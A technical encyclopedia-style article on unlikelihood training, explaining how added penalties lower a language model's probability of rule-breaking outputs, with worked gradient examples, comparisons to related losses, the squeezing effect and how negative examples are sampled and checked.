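# Unlikelihood training: lowering the probability of outputs that break a rule

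## Likelihood training and the ways to stop a model breaking a rule

Unlikelihood training makes a sequence model, such as a language model, less likely to produce outputs that break a rule. Ordinary training raises the probability of good examples. Unlikelihood training does this too, and adds a penalty that grows with the probability the model gives to outputs a check has rejected. *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method to stop language models from repeating themselves, and later work applied the idea to dialogue, formal languages and road traffic.

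Each of these uses has a constraint, which is a rule that an output must satisfy, and a check, which is the program, classifier, label or person that determines whether an output breaks the rule. For example, a small model might generate strings of exactly four brackets, each round or square. The constraint is that brackets must balance, so every opening bracket needs a closing bracket of the same kind, in the right order. `[()]` and `()[]` pass, and `[(])` fails. Eight of the 256 possible strings pass.

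### One token at a time

Language models build a sequence out of tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words. The bracket model has four of them. The probability of a whole sequence $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the prefix before it:

$$p(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

The model's probability for `[()]` is the probability of starting with `[`, times the probability of `(` after `[`, and so on to the end. If the model is given an input, such as a sentence to translate, each of these probabilities also depends on that input.

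At each position the network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum. Suppose that after `[(` the logits are 3 for `)`, 1 for `]` and 0 for each of the opening brackets. Softmax then gives 0.81, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.04. Only `)` can still lead to a balanced string of four brackets, so the check forbids the other three tokens. Their total probability, 0.19, is the model's rejected-token mass. Softmax never outputs exactly zero, so every forbidden token keeps at least a small probability.

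Likelihood training adjusts the network's parameters so that the training examples become as probable as possible. In practice it minimises

$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

over all the examples. If the training string is `[()]`, the third position contributes −log 0.81, or 0.21, and the contribution falls to zero as the probability of `)` approaches one. Welleck (2021), in *Order and Learning in Sequential Neural Structured Prediction*, gives the reasons why this became the standard method. Transformers, the usual network design for language, can compute the losses at all positions in parallel. The method needs no labels beyond the sequences themselves, and with unlimited data and a large enough model it recovers the true distribution.

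Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perfect model has a perplexity of 1, and one that spreads its probability evenly over the four brackets has a perplexity of 4.

Generating a string from these probabilities requires a decoding method. Greedy search picks the most probable token at every step. Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial strings, say five. At each step it extends each of them with every token and keeps the five most probable results. With one partial string, it is the same as greedy search. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so over many draws it will occasionally pick a very improbable token. Two variants exclude the least probable tokens. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least some threshold,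 such as 0.9.

Under plain sampling, even a small probability of forbidden tokens adds up over a string. If a model gives these tokens a total probability of 1% at each of 32 positions, about 27% of its strings will contain a violation.

### Why a good likelihood is not enough

Take two models at the second position of a training string that begins `[(`.

| Token after `[` | Allowed? | Model A | Model B |
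|---|---|---|---|
| `(` (the training token) | yes | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| `[` | yes | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| `]` | yes | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| `)` | no | 0.02 | 0.58 |

Both models have a loss of 0.92 here because the loss depends only on the probability of the training token. With greedy search, model A continues correctly and model B breaks the rule. With sampling, model A breaks the rule 2% of the time and model B 58% of the time. Welleck constructs a similar pair of models that have equal perplexity on a whole dataset but different greedy outputs. According to Welleck and colleagues, one of the main flaws of likelihood training is that it fits the entire distribution and gives little weight to the top of the ranking, which greedy and beam search use.

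Over a larger training set, model B would do worse than model A, because some strings continue with `[` or `]` and model B gives those tokens almost no probability. So likelihood training lowers the probability of forbidden tokens, but only as a by-product of raising the probability of tokens that occur. It treats a forbidden token the same as a legal one that is absent from the example. *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction* (2016) states that under this objective "all negative outputs are equally wrong".

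In training, every prefix comes from a human-written or otherwise correct example, but in use the prefix is the model's own output, so an early mistake leads to prefixes that the training data never covered. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, tested unfamiliar prefixes on a larger version of the bracket task. They trained a small transformer on balanced strings of 32 brackets, about a fifth of them square, and it reached 100% accuracy on held-out strings of the same kind. Then they reversed the mix, so that four fifths were square, and had the model complete 10,000 such prefixes of 25 to 31 brackets. Plain sampling broke the rule about 462 times and nucleus sampling 240 times. On prefixes where the model had already gone wrong once, greedy search did no better than nucleus sampling,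 and each completed about a third correctly. Erasing the last eight brackets and generating them again raised the figure to 79%. This suggests that the prefix, more than unlucky sampling, caused much of the trouble.

How much exposure bias matters for ordinary text is less clear. *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the question as still in dispute, and studies a separate source of error that does not depend on a mismatch between training and generation. When no setting of the parameters can reproduce the true distribution, likelihood training may settle on a model whose error exceeds the best achievable one by a factor proportional to the sequence length, even with infinite data. A rare context contributes little to the error but can contribute a large loss, summed over all its positions, so training fits it at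 the expense of common contexts. When the model family does contain the true distribution, likelihood training can avoid this growth of error entirely, according to an earlier result cited in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025).

Recent models make few bracket errors in everyday code. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) tested seven older models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, on closing nested calls in a line of Python. All seven were right every time when the line needed one or two closing brackets. Most did badly at three and four, and the GPT-2 models never got four right. By contrast, *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) found that only 0.39% of 13,472 answers from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct were empty or failed Python's syntax check. Common syntax appears in the training data millions of times,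 but constraints that the data rarely or never illustrate are harder for models to follow.

### Four places to act

Any method for stopping a model breaking a rule starts with a check for whether an output breaks it. A few lines of code can check exactly whether brackets balance, but a language model can be a much worse judge. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2, since superseded, classified a string of 11 brackets as balanced, although an odd number of brackets can't balance. In Fetanat's study, Python's parser rejected some of one damaged model's answers, and a judge model with 72 billion parameters approved 61% of those.

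With a check in hand, a developer can lower the probability of a violation during training. This is what the unlikelihood loss does. At position $t$ the check, or some rule of thumb, supplies a set $C_t$ of negative candidates, which are tokens whose probability should fall, and the training program adds up minus the logarithm of one minus the probability of each. With a weight $\alpha$ on this penalty, the full loss at the position is

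$$L_t = -\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{c \in C_t} \log\bigl(1 - p(c \mid y_{<t})\bigr)$$

If `)` is the negative candidate in the table above and $\alpha$ is 1, model A's loss rises from 0.92 to 0.94 and model B's rises from 0.92 to 1.78, so the two models no longer have the same loss. The method needs negative examples and a way to identify which token was at fault. It makes outputs that break the rule less likely, but doesn't guarantee that any single output will follow it.

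In reinforcement learning, the training program generates whole strings from the current model, the check gives each unbalanced string a negative score (the reward penalty), and the update makes low-scoring strings less probable. This method needs only a number for each finished output, but again it guarantees nothing about any particular output. It also needs a decent starting point. RBC Borealis' *Tutorial #7* explains that a model with random parameters almost never generates anything worth a reward, which is why reward training usually follows likelihood training. The tutorial also explains that if the program learns only from human examples, and each earns the maximum reward, the objective reduces to likelihood training. This matters for every method here, because it means the new information comes from lower-quality outputs.

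The other two options don't change the model's parameters. Constrained decoding blocks forbidden tokens while the model generates. For example, after `[(` the decoder sets three of the four probabilities to zero and rescales the fourth, so `)` goes from 0.81 to 1. The decoder needs a check that can tell whether a prefix still has a valid completion. If that check is exact, every finished string obeys the constraint, although the blocking can distort the relative probabilities of the legal strings.

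Rejection sampling generates a complete string, checks it and starts again if it fails. It needs only a check on finished outputs, and it guarantees that any string it returns has passed, but not that it will return one in a reasonable time. A bracket model that gives every string equal probability would need 32 attempts on average to produce one of the eight balanced strings. Botta and colleagues analyze an extreme case with two tokens, a uniform model and a single valid string of length $D$. Rejecting whole strings then takes $2^D D$ calls to the model on average, while rejecting token by token with a perfect prefix check takes $2D$. For $D = 32$, that is about 137 billion calls compared with 64.

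Real prefix checks are rarely perfect. In their larger bracket experiment, the researchers trained a one-layer classifier to spot bad prefixes and let the decoder go back four tokens, up to four times per string. Violations under plain sampling fell by more than half, from 462 to 200 in 10,000, but the method still doesn't guarantee that an output follows the rule.

Blocking and discarding require a check on every output for as long as the model is in use. Changing the model requires checks only during training, so it can use ones that are too slow or expensive to run live, such as human labels. With any of the four methods, an output can follow the rule and still be wrong in other ways. For example, code can parse but compute the wrong answer.

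### Older methods that learn from wrong outputs

The principle behind the unlikelihood loss predates neural language models. Structured prediction, a branch of machine learning, deals with outputs made of interdependent parts, such as sequences and trees. Several of its methods raise the scores of true outputs and lower those of the model's own wrong ones. Collins did this in *Discriminative Training Methods for Hidden Markov Models* (2002) for tasks such as labelling each word in a sentence with its part of speech. His algorithm, the structured perceptron, finds the labelling that the current model scores highest. If that labelling is wrong, the algorithm adds the features of the correct labelling to the weights and subtracts those of the wrong one. Energy-based models, which Welleck and colleagues also name as related to unlikelihood training, assign every output a number called its energy.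 Training lowers the energy of true outputs and raises that of wrong ones.

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, brought a related method to neural translation. The model generates several candidate outputs, each candidate receives a cost, and training minimises the average cost, weighted by the model's probabilities:

$$L_{\text{risk}} = \sum_{u \in U} \text{cost}(u)\, \frac{p(u)}{\sum_{u' \in U} p(u')}$$

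Here $U$ is the set of candidates. Let the penalty be 1 for an unbalanced string and 0 for a balanced one. If the candidates are `[()]` with probability 0.30 and `[(])` with probability 0.10, the risk is 0.10/0.40 = 0.25, and training can reduce it only by shifting probability from the second string to the first. Any program can compute the penalty, even one that isn't differentiable. *Enhancing Small Language Models for Power Outage Report Generation* (2026) applies the method to small language models.

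*Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (Edunov, Ott and colleagues, 2017) compared several such losses on translation and summarisation and found that they performed about equally well. Adding the human reference translation to the candidates could make training unstable. The model learned to give low probability to nearly everything, with the reference only slightly more probable than the rest. A loss that rewards only the gap between good and bad outputs allows this. The likelihood term in the unlikelihood objective counteracts it, because that term rises whenever the probability of the good example falls.

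For the string `[(])`, minimum risk training applies the penalty of 1 equally to all four brackets, including the first two, which could begin a correct string. The unlikelihood loss can penalize the third bracket alone, which is the one that breaks the rule.

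## How the unlikelihood loss moves probability

Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The effect of the unlikelihood loss is easiest to see at the logits. The push on a logit is minus the derivative of the loss with respect to that logit, so a positive push raises the logit and a negative push lowers it. In a real network, the step changes parameters that all prefixes share, so it also shifts predictions at similar prefixes.

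### The gradient of the combined loss

Softmax ties the probabilities together. If $a_j$ is the logit of token $j$, the probability of a token $c$ responds to the logits like this:

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial a_c} = p_c(1-p_c), \qquad \frac{\partial p_c}{\partial a_j} = -p_c\,p_j \quad (j \neq c)$$

Let $p_*$ be the probability of the training token. The likelihood term $-\log p_*$ gives a push of $1-p_*$ on that token's logit and $-p_j$ on every other. For the penalty $-\log(1-p_c)$, the chain rule divides the derivatives above by $1-p_c$. For the negative candidate this cancels the factor $1-p_c$ and leaves a push of $-p_c$. Every other token gets a push of $p_j\,p_c/(1-p_c)$. Adding the two terms, with weight $\alpha$ on the penalty, gives the gradient that Welleck and colleagues derive:

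$$\begin{aligned}
\text{training token:}\quad & 1 - p_* + \alpha\,p_*\,\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}\\
\text{negative candidate:}\quad & -(1+\alpha)\,p_c\\
\text{any other token:}\quad & -p_j + \alpha\,p_j\,\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose the training token has a probability of 0.3, the negative candidate 0.6 and one other token 0.1, and the weight is 1. The last two columns of the table show the probabilities after a step that adds a tenth of each token's push to that token's logit.

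| Token | Probability | Push, likelihood alone | Push, combined loss | After a step, likelihood alone | After a step, combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training token | 0.3 | +0.7 | +1.15 | 0.326 | 0.347 |
| Negative candidate | 0.6 | −0.6 | −1.2 | 0.573 | 0.549 |
| Other token | 0.1 | −0.1 | +0.05 | 0.100 | 0.104 |

The pushes in each column add up to zero, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

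Likelihood training already pushes the negative candidate's logit down by its probability, and the penalty multiplies that push by $1+\alpha$. The penalty changes the third token more. Likelihood alone lowers its logit, as it does for every token except the training token, but the combined loss raises it because the candidate's odds, $p_c/(1-p_c)$, are 1.5. With a weight of 1, this happens whenever the candidate has more than half of the probability. For other weights, the threshold is $1/(1+\alpha)$. Above this threshold, the combined loss no longer pushes down alternatives that happen to be absent from this example.

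### Three penalties compared

Two other ways to lower the probability $p$ of a bad token are to minimise $\log p$, which reverses likelihood training, and to minimise the expected violation rate, which is the share of sampled outputs that break the rule. For a single token at a single position, that rate is $p$.

He and Glass (2019), in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, start from the violation rate. Let $c(y)$ be 1 if output $y$ breaks the rule and 0 if it doesn't. The rate is the sum of $p(y)\,c(y)$ over all possible outputs, which are far too many to list. The log-derivative trick turns its gradient into an average that a program can estimate from samples. The derivative of $\log p$ is the derivative of $p$ divided by $p$, so $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, and

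$$\nabla \sum_y p(y)\,c(y) = \sum_y p(y)\,c(y)\,\nabla \log p(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\bigl[c(y)\,\nabla \log p(y)\bigr]$$

The program draws an output, checks it and, if the output breaks the rule, takes a step that lowers $\log p(y)$. For a single bad token, that step pushes the logit down by $1-p$. The program draws the token with probability $p$, so the average push is $p(1-p)$, which equals the derivative of $p$ with respect to the logit.

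| Loss | Downward push on the bad token's logit | at p = 0.99 | at p = 0.6 | at p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikelihood, −log(1 − p) | p | 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| log p | 1 − p | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.99 |
| Expected violation rate, p | p(1 − p) | 0.0099 | 0.24 | 0.0099 |

All three losses depend on the logits only through $p$, so their gradients with respect to the logits point in the same direction and differ only in size. The gradient of the violation rate is $p$ times the gradient of $\log p$, and the gradient of the unlikelihood loss is the odds, $p/(1-p)$, times the gradient of $\log p$.

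The unlikelihood push therefore fades as the bad token becomes rare. Zhang (2026), in *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing*, proves a version of this for a set of forbidden tokens with total probability $m$. If the penalty is $-\log(1-m)$, the absolute values of the pushes sum to $2m$. In one of Zhang's parsers, likelihood training alone cut $m$ from about 14% to below 2% within the first sixth of training. The penalty's total push would therefore shrink from about 0.28 to less than 0.04, and the penalty would have little effect after that.

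When training minimises $\log p$ instead, the push approaches its maximum of 1 as the token becomes rare. The loss also has no lower limit, because $\log p$ goes to minus infinity as $p$ goes to zero. Training can therefore keep lowering the loss forever by making an already negligible token even less likely, while the updates disturb everything else the model has learned.

He and Glass minimised $\log p$ on bad replies and found in early experiments that they had to mix in ordinary likelihood updates to preserve the model's original performance. Even then, in their first experiment, common words in their list of malicious sentences sometimes became improbable in normal text, which they fixed by exempting a few common tokens. In a second experiment, the model began to write long, ungrammatical replies, probably because every negative example contains the end-of-sentence token and so penalised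 it. They fixed this by cutting the penalty on that token to a tenth. An unlikelihood penalty on the same tokens would also have done some harm, since common words often have a high probability in context, but it would have weakened as the tokens became less probable.

*RIFT* (2026), a method for fine-tuning on both good and bad outputs, replaces $\log p$ with $p-1$ for the bad ones. The stated reason is that the gradient of $\log p$ with respect to $p$ is $1/p$, which grows without bound as $p$ approaches zero. For a single token, the replacement has the same gradient as the violation rate. But the gradient of $\log p$ with respect to the token's logit never exceeds 1. The damage occurs because this gradient stays close to 1 when $p$ is already near zero and lowering it further gains nothing.

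When $p$ is 0.99, the odds reach 99, but the probabilities they multiply add up to only 0.01, so the pushes on all the other tokens total 0.99. Likelihood training pushes just as hard on a training token with a probability of 0.01. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning*, nevertheless cite the odds of 99, warn that gradients on the other tokens will explode, and suggest a weight as small as 0.0001. The loss itself does grow without limit as $p$ approaches 1, so Zhang's code treats $1-m$ as at least one millionth before taking the logarithm.

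### Penalties on sampled mistakes

The unlikelihood push on a bad token averages $p$, the token's probability, only if the penalty applies every time the prefix comes up in training. Some training programs penalise a bad token only when the model has just sampled it. The push of $p$ then occurs with probability $p$, so it averages $p^2$. For a token with a probability of 0.01, the average push is 0.0001, a hundredth of what it would be if the token were penalised every time.

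The log-derivative trick doesn't have this problem because its step on a sampled mistake is $1-p$, which stays close to 1 and makes up for the rarity of the samples. With the unlikelihood loss, the step shrinks as the samples become rarer. Its average update is the gradient of $-\log(1-p) - p$, a function roughly equal to $p^2/2$ when $p$ is small.

Suppose a bad token has a probability of 0.01, the remaining probability is spread thinly over a large vocabulary, and each step subtracts the average gradient from the logits. Minimising $\log p$ more than halves the bad token's probability in one step. The unlikelihood loss takes about 100 steps to halve it if the token is always on the list of penalised tokens, and about 15,000 if it is penalised only when the model samples it.

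With greedy search, the model generates a given bad token either every time it reaches the prefix or never. Welleck and colleagues used greedy search to produce the continuations for their sequence-level training, so each penalised token was the model's top choice and usually had a sizeable probability. This method suits a model that will also run with greedy search, but it doesn't penalise a violation that has a 1% chance under sampling, because greedy search never produces it.

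Checking tokens before the model samples them avoids the problem. At each position in the training text, Zhang's program tests the 32 most probable next tokens and penalises all the forbidden ones.

### Whole sequences

It might seem natural to treat a bad output as a unit and minimise $-\log(1-P)$, where $P$ is the probability of the whole sequence. This barely works for long outputs. If a sequence has 100 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, $P$ is $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.000027. The push on the token at position $t$ is

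$$-\frac{P}{1-P}\,(1-p_t)$$

which comes to about −0.0000027. Applying the penalty to each token separately gives a push of −0.9, about 340,000 times as strong. The whole-sequence loss is close to zero because the sequence is already rare, like almost any particular text of that length. The model can still break the same rule often, through a large number of similar sequences that are each just as rare.

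For this reason the unlikelihood loss works token by token. Even the sequence-level version of Welleck and colleagues adds up separate token penalties over a continuation that the model generated. The push from minimising $\log P$ doesn't vanish in this way, because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. Each token in the example gets a push of −0.1 however long the sequence is.

The drawback of a token-by-token penalty is that it lowers the probability of every token it covers, including those that aren't mistakes. In a 100-token sequence, lowering just one token's probability from 0.9 to 0.009 makes the whole sequence 100 times less likely, and the other 99 tokens may be good in other texts. Mu and colleagues penalise every token of incorrect solutions to maths problems, and much of such a solution is likely to be correct algebra. This seems a better reason than exploding gradients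 for the small weight they give the penalty. Adding the penalty also had little effect on accuracy. Before any reinforcement learning, their 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 25.6% on six maths benchmarks with the penalty and 26.2% without it.

### Several forbidden tokens at once

At many positions, the check forbids more than one token. Welleck and colleagues add up a separate penalty for each candidate, while Zhang applies one penalty to their total probability:

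$$-\sum_{c \in C} \log(1-p_c) \qquad \text{or} \qquad -\log\Bigl(1-\sum_{c \in C} p_c\Bigr)$$

The two are the same with one candidate and nearly the same with several rare ones. They differ when the forbidden tokens have a lot of probability, because each separate penalty pushes up every token except its own, including the other forbidden ones. Suppose one forbidden token has a probability of 0.6, another has 0.05, and the only legal token has 0.35.

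| Token | Probability | Push, separate penalties | Push, penalty on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | 0.6 | −0.57 | −0.6 |
| Forbidden | 0.05 | +0.025 | −0.05 |
| Legal | 0.35 | +0.54 | +0.65 |

When two forbidden tokens have separate penalties and one has a probability above one half, training raises the logit of the other. This stops once the larger probability falls below one half, so the error corrects itself, but it slows training.

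Separate penalties have a more serious problem when many forbidden tokens each have a small probability. Suppose 1,000 forbidden tokens have a probability of 0.0009 each, or 0.9 in total. A penalty on the total gives them a combined downward push of 0.9. Separate penalties mostly cancel each other out, leaving a combined push of only about 0.09. This is because the sum of many tiny penalties almost equals the total probability $m$, so it acts like a penalty on the expected violation rate, which gives a push of $m(1-m)$.

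Penalizing the forbidden tokens' total probability seems better when the check identifies exactly which tokens are forbidden. When the list comes from a rough rule, such as forbidding every word that has already appeared in the text, many of the listed tokens are legitimate. Pushing their combined probability towards zero then makes less sense, and the milder separate penalties on each token may do less harm.

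### Where the removed probability goes

The unlikelihood penalty raises the logits of all the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) and *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) derive the same proportionality for reinforcement learning that lowers the probability of a sampled error. A training step therefore changes the ratios between the other tokens' probabilities, which constrained decoding keeps intact. For example, the logit of a token with a probability of 0.4 rises four times as much as that of a token with a probability of 0.1.

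This matters when the list of negative candidates is incomplete. In the task with four brackets, only `)` can follow `[(`. Suppose the model gives `]` a probability of 0.5, `[` 0.4 and `)` 0.1, and the program penalises only `]`, because the model drew that token. The pushes are −0.5 on `]`, +0.4 on `[` and +0.1 on `)`, so the largest upward push goes to `[`, which is also forbidden.

On training text, the likelihood term counteracts this. With `)` as the training token and a weight of 1, the push on `[` is zero and the push on `)` is +1. A continuation that the model generated has no training token, so the penalty acts alone and `[` gets the full +0.4. The program can penalise `[` later, when the model draws it, or the check can list every forbidden token from the start.

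#### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, found that lowering the probability of a bad output can also lower the probability of good ones. They studied Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model to widen the gap between the log probabilities of a preferred response and a rejected one. After long training, the preferred responses often become less probable too. In one run, every response that the researchers tracked lost probability, including rephrased versions of the preferred one, except for the text formed by the model's own top choice at each position. The log probability of that text rose from −113 to −63. They call this the squeezing effect, in which probability moves to whatever was already most probable.

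They reproduced it in a simple classifier with 50 classes by taking one step against a chosen class. When all classes were about equally likely, the lost probability spread evenly over the rest. When a few classes were more likely than the rest and the step targeted the most likely one, the others in that group gained. When the step targeted a class with a probability of around 0.00001, the most likely class gained a lot and every other class fell sharply, including the others in that group.

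The same thing happens on a small scale with four tokens. A token's probability rises only if its push is larger than the average push, weighted by probability. For a small step against a bad token with probability $p$, that means token $j$ gains only if

$$p_j > \sum_{k \neq c} p_k^2 - p(1-p)$$

The condition is the same for all three losses because they push the logits in the same direction. In the table below, the threshold is 0.65, so only the top token can gain probability. The last two columns show the result of adding the full pushes to the logits once.

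| Token | Before | After minimising log p | After unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top token | 0.80 | 0.8902 | 0.8012 |
| Legal alternative | 0.15 | 0.0871 | 0.1492 |
| Legal alternative | 0.04 | 0.0208 | 0.0398 |
| Bad token | 0.01 | 0.0019 | 0.0098 |

The squeezing effect also applies to the unlikelihood loss, but at this probability the gradient is about a hundredth as large as when minimising $\log p$. The first alternative loses 0.5% of its probability in a step with the unlikelihood loss, compared with 42% in a step that minimises $\log p$.

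If the steps are small and the penalty acts alone, all three losses move the logits along the same path at different speeds. Lowering a bad token's probability from 0.01 to 0.001 therefore harms the legal alternatives equally under all three, even though the unlikelihood loss pushes more weakly. The unlikelihood loss is safer because it nearly stops moving the logits once the token is rare.

A later experiment suggests that this is enough to prevent most of the damage. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, multiply the rejected response's term in DPO by a gate that falls towards zero as the response becomes improbable. When the geometric mean of its token probabilities is 0.01, the gate is 0.011. The unlikelihood loss has almost the same factor built in, since the odds at 0.01 are 0.010. The researchers trained Pythia-410M, a small language model, on 5,000 pairs of chat responses.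 They measured the changes in log probability:

| Method | Preferred responses | Unrelated responses | Gap between preferred and rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | −27.55 | +14.45 |
| DPO with the gate | +1.17 | −1.42 | +8.48 |

A fall of 11.9 makes a response about 150,000 times less probable. With the gate, preferred responses became slightly more probable, and unrelated ones lost much less. The gate also slows the growth of the gap, so the signal to raise preferred responses lasts longer, which may account for some of the improvement. Cal-DPO, a variant that aims for a fixed target instead of an ever wider gap, reached +1.03 and −3.02 without a gate, so fading isn't the only remedy. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which covers models that take images as well as text, also traces squeezing to oversized gradients from rejected answers that were already improbable.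 These experiments used DPO and its variants, so they support the case for the unlikelihood loss only indirectly.

Another way to avoid penalising improbable outputs is to choose examples that the model is likely to produce, such as on-policy examples, which the current model generated. Before running DPO, Ren and Sutherland trained the model to make both the preferred and the rejected responses more probable. This weakened squeezing. After four epochs of DPO (passes through the data), a ChatGPT judge preferred the resulting model's responses to those from standard training in 69% of comparisons, and a Claude judge did so in 60%. Mouiche and Bahi got less benefit from the same idea. With the extra training, preferred responses fell by 12.20 instead of 11.90, although unrelated ones fell by 20.27 instead of 27.55.

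#### Where training settles

Mixing in likelihood training limits squeezing further. Suppose token $i$ follows a certain prefix in a share $q_i$ of the training text, and the penalty on token $c$ applies at every visit to that prefix. If the model can fit each prefix freely, training settles where the average pushes are zero:

$$p_c = \frac{q_c}{1+\alpha}, \qquad p_j = q_j\,\frac{1-p_c}{1-q_c} \quad (j \neq c)$$

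A weight of 1 halves the token's probability, and a weight of 9 cuts it to a tenth. The other tokens keep the same proportions to one another as in the training text, so no squeezing remains. If the bad token never follows the prefix in the training text, likelihood training alone would eventually reduce its probability to zero, and the penalty only speeds this up.

Minimising $\log p$ with the same weight gives such a balance only if $\alpha$ is smaller than $q_c$. For a token that follows the prefix 2% of the time, a weight of 0.05 is above this limit, so the loss keeps falling as the token's probability approaches zero.

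Real models share parameters between prefixes, and most prefixes appear only once in training, so the models reach this balance only roughly. Model-generated continuations have no training token to restore the proportions. Welleck and colleagues therefore alternate at random between penalizing generated text and making ordinary updates on human-written text, in about equal numbers.

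## How negative examples are drawn, checked and assigned blame

The formulas above take the list of negative candidates as given. A training program has to produce that list, usually by repeating these steps:

1. Choose a prompt from the training data.
2. Generate one or more outputs from the current model.
3. Run the check on each output.
4. In each output that fails, mark the tokens at fault.
5. Add the unlikelihood loss for each marked token, given the text before it.
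6. Add the likelihood loss on good examples.
7. Update the model's parameters and return to step 1 with the updated model.

For example, if the prompt is `[` and the model generates `[(])`, the program marks the third bracket. A correct string such as `[()]` is used for the likelihood term.

### Where the bad outputs come from

On-policy outputs contain the current model's mistakes at about the rate it makes them. But generating them is slow, so some programs collect bad outputs once, from an earlier model, and reuse them.

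He, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Continue and When to Stop*, collected negative examples from small language models that sometimes repeat themselves in maths solutions until they run out of space. One such solution contained the same equation 126 times. Before training, the researchers generated solutions with the starting model and saved repeated passages. Each update then combined 16 of these passages with 32 new solutions from the current model. The main training signal came from a frozen copy of the model that was given the reference answers.

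They also tried two other sets of negatives. One came from a model that had already been through the main training. For the other, GPT-5 removed harmless repetitions, such as restatements of the problem. All four runs below use a 1.7-billion-parameter model and include another loss that teaches the model when to stop.

| Source of the repeated passages | Correct answers | Answers cut off at the length limit |
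|---|---|---|
| None (no unlikelihood loss) | 26.34% | 6.46% |
| Starting model | 27.82% | 4.77% |
| Model after the main training | 28.38% | 3.50% |
| Starting model, filtered by GPT-5 | 27.82% | 3.26% |

The tests used only 100 problems, so the differences in accuracy could be due to chance. The drop in cut-off answers is larger and suggests that both the penalty and the choice of negatives matter.

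Other methods use negative examples whose errors are hard to spot. *Hard Negative Sample-Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (2025) samples several solutions to each problem and selects flawed ones that are nearly right and that the model was confident in. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a separate model to write well-reasoned solutions with wrong answers. Both use these solutions for preference training, such as DPO. Plausible errors also suit the unlikelihood loss, which has little effect on outputs that the model would never write. But a plausible bad output consists mostly of good text, so it matters more which of its tokens the program penalises.

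Bad outputs can also come from outside the model. People may have labelled them, as in datasets of contradictory dialogue replies, or another program may have discarded them. Regenwetter, Giannone and colleagues (2023), in *Constraining Generative Models for Engineering Design with Negative Data*, note that some engineering datasets come from programs that generate designs and discard the invalid ones, which can then serve as negatives with almost no extra work. They used negative data to train a generative adversarial network, a different kind of generator. On some problems it produced a sixth as many invalid designs as a standard model, after training on an eighth as much data.

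A program can also create bad outputs on purpose. In *Challenging Instances are Worth Learning*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) scrambled conversations and had a language model reply to them. The replies were fluent and on topic but usually didn't fit the original conversation. To avoid replies that did fit, they generated several and kept the one with the highest perplexity given the original conversation. They used these replies to train a system that chooses among ten candidates. On customer-service conversations, its first choice was right 66.1% of the time, up from 61.0%.

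For unlikelihood training, this filter would have a cost, because it selects replies to which the model already gives a low probability.

### How many outputs to generate

Sampling can reveal errors that greedy search never produces, but it may take many attempts. If 1% of outputs break the rule, the chance that eight samples contain at least one violation is

$$1 - 0.99^8 \approx 0.077$$

or about 8%. The other 92% of the time, the program generates eight outputs and finds nothing to penalise. It would need about 300 samples for a 95% chance of finding a violation. This assumes that failures are independent, and the chance for a typical prompt is lower if they cluster on the same inputs.

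The problem grows as training succeeds. Once the violation rate has fallen to 0.1%, eight samples contain a violation only 0.8% of the time.

Checking the possible next tokens in the training text, as Zhang's program does, avoids this problem. This can be done by an automaton, a simple machine that reads one token at a time and tracks which tokens may come next. Simple rules, such as a rule against repeating a phrase, also work. A classifier or a human reviewer usually has to see a finished output.

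### When the check is wrong

A check can miss a bad output or flag a good one. Flagging a good output is usually worse for unlikelihood training, because it trains the model to avoid something correct. A missed violation simply goes unpenalized, although the model may drift towards the kinds of violation that the check misses.

Even an accurate check can flag more good outputs than bad ones if violations are rare. Suppose that 2% of outputs are bad, and that the check catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of good outputs. Out of 1,000 outputs:

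| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Good outputs | 49 | 931 | 980 |

Of the 67 flagged outputs, 49 are good, so about 73% of the negatives are mislabeled. To bring this below 10%, the check would have to flag no more than about 0.2% of good outputs. Successful training raises the share of mislabeled negatives, because bad outputs become rarer while the check keeps flagging good ones at the same rate. When only 0.5% of outputs are bad, 92% of the negatives are good outputs.

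Wrong rejections are common. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 maths answers that a rule-based checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. They counted an answer as correct only if two language models both judged it correct. When they reviewed 200 of the answers counted as correct by hand, 199 were. The most common causes of the wrong rejections were differences in language, formatting and notation.

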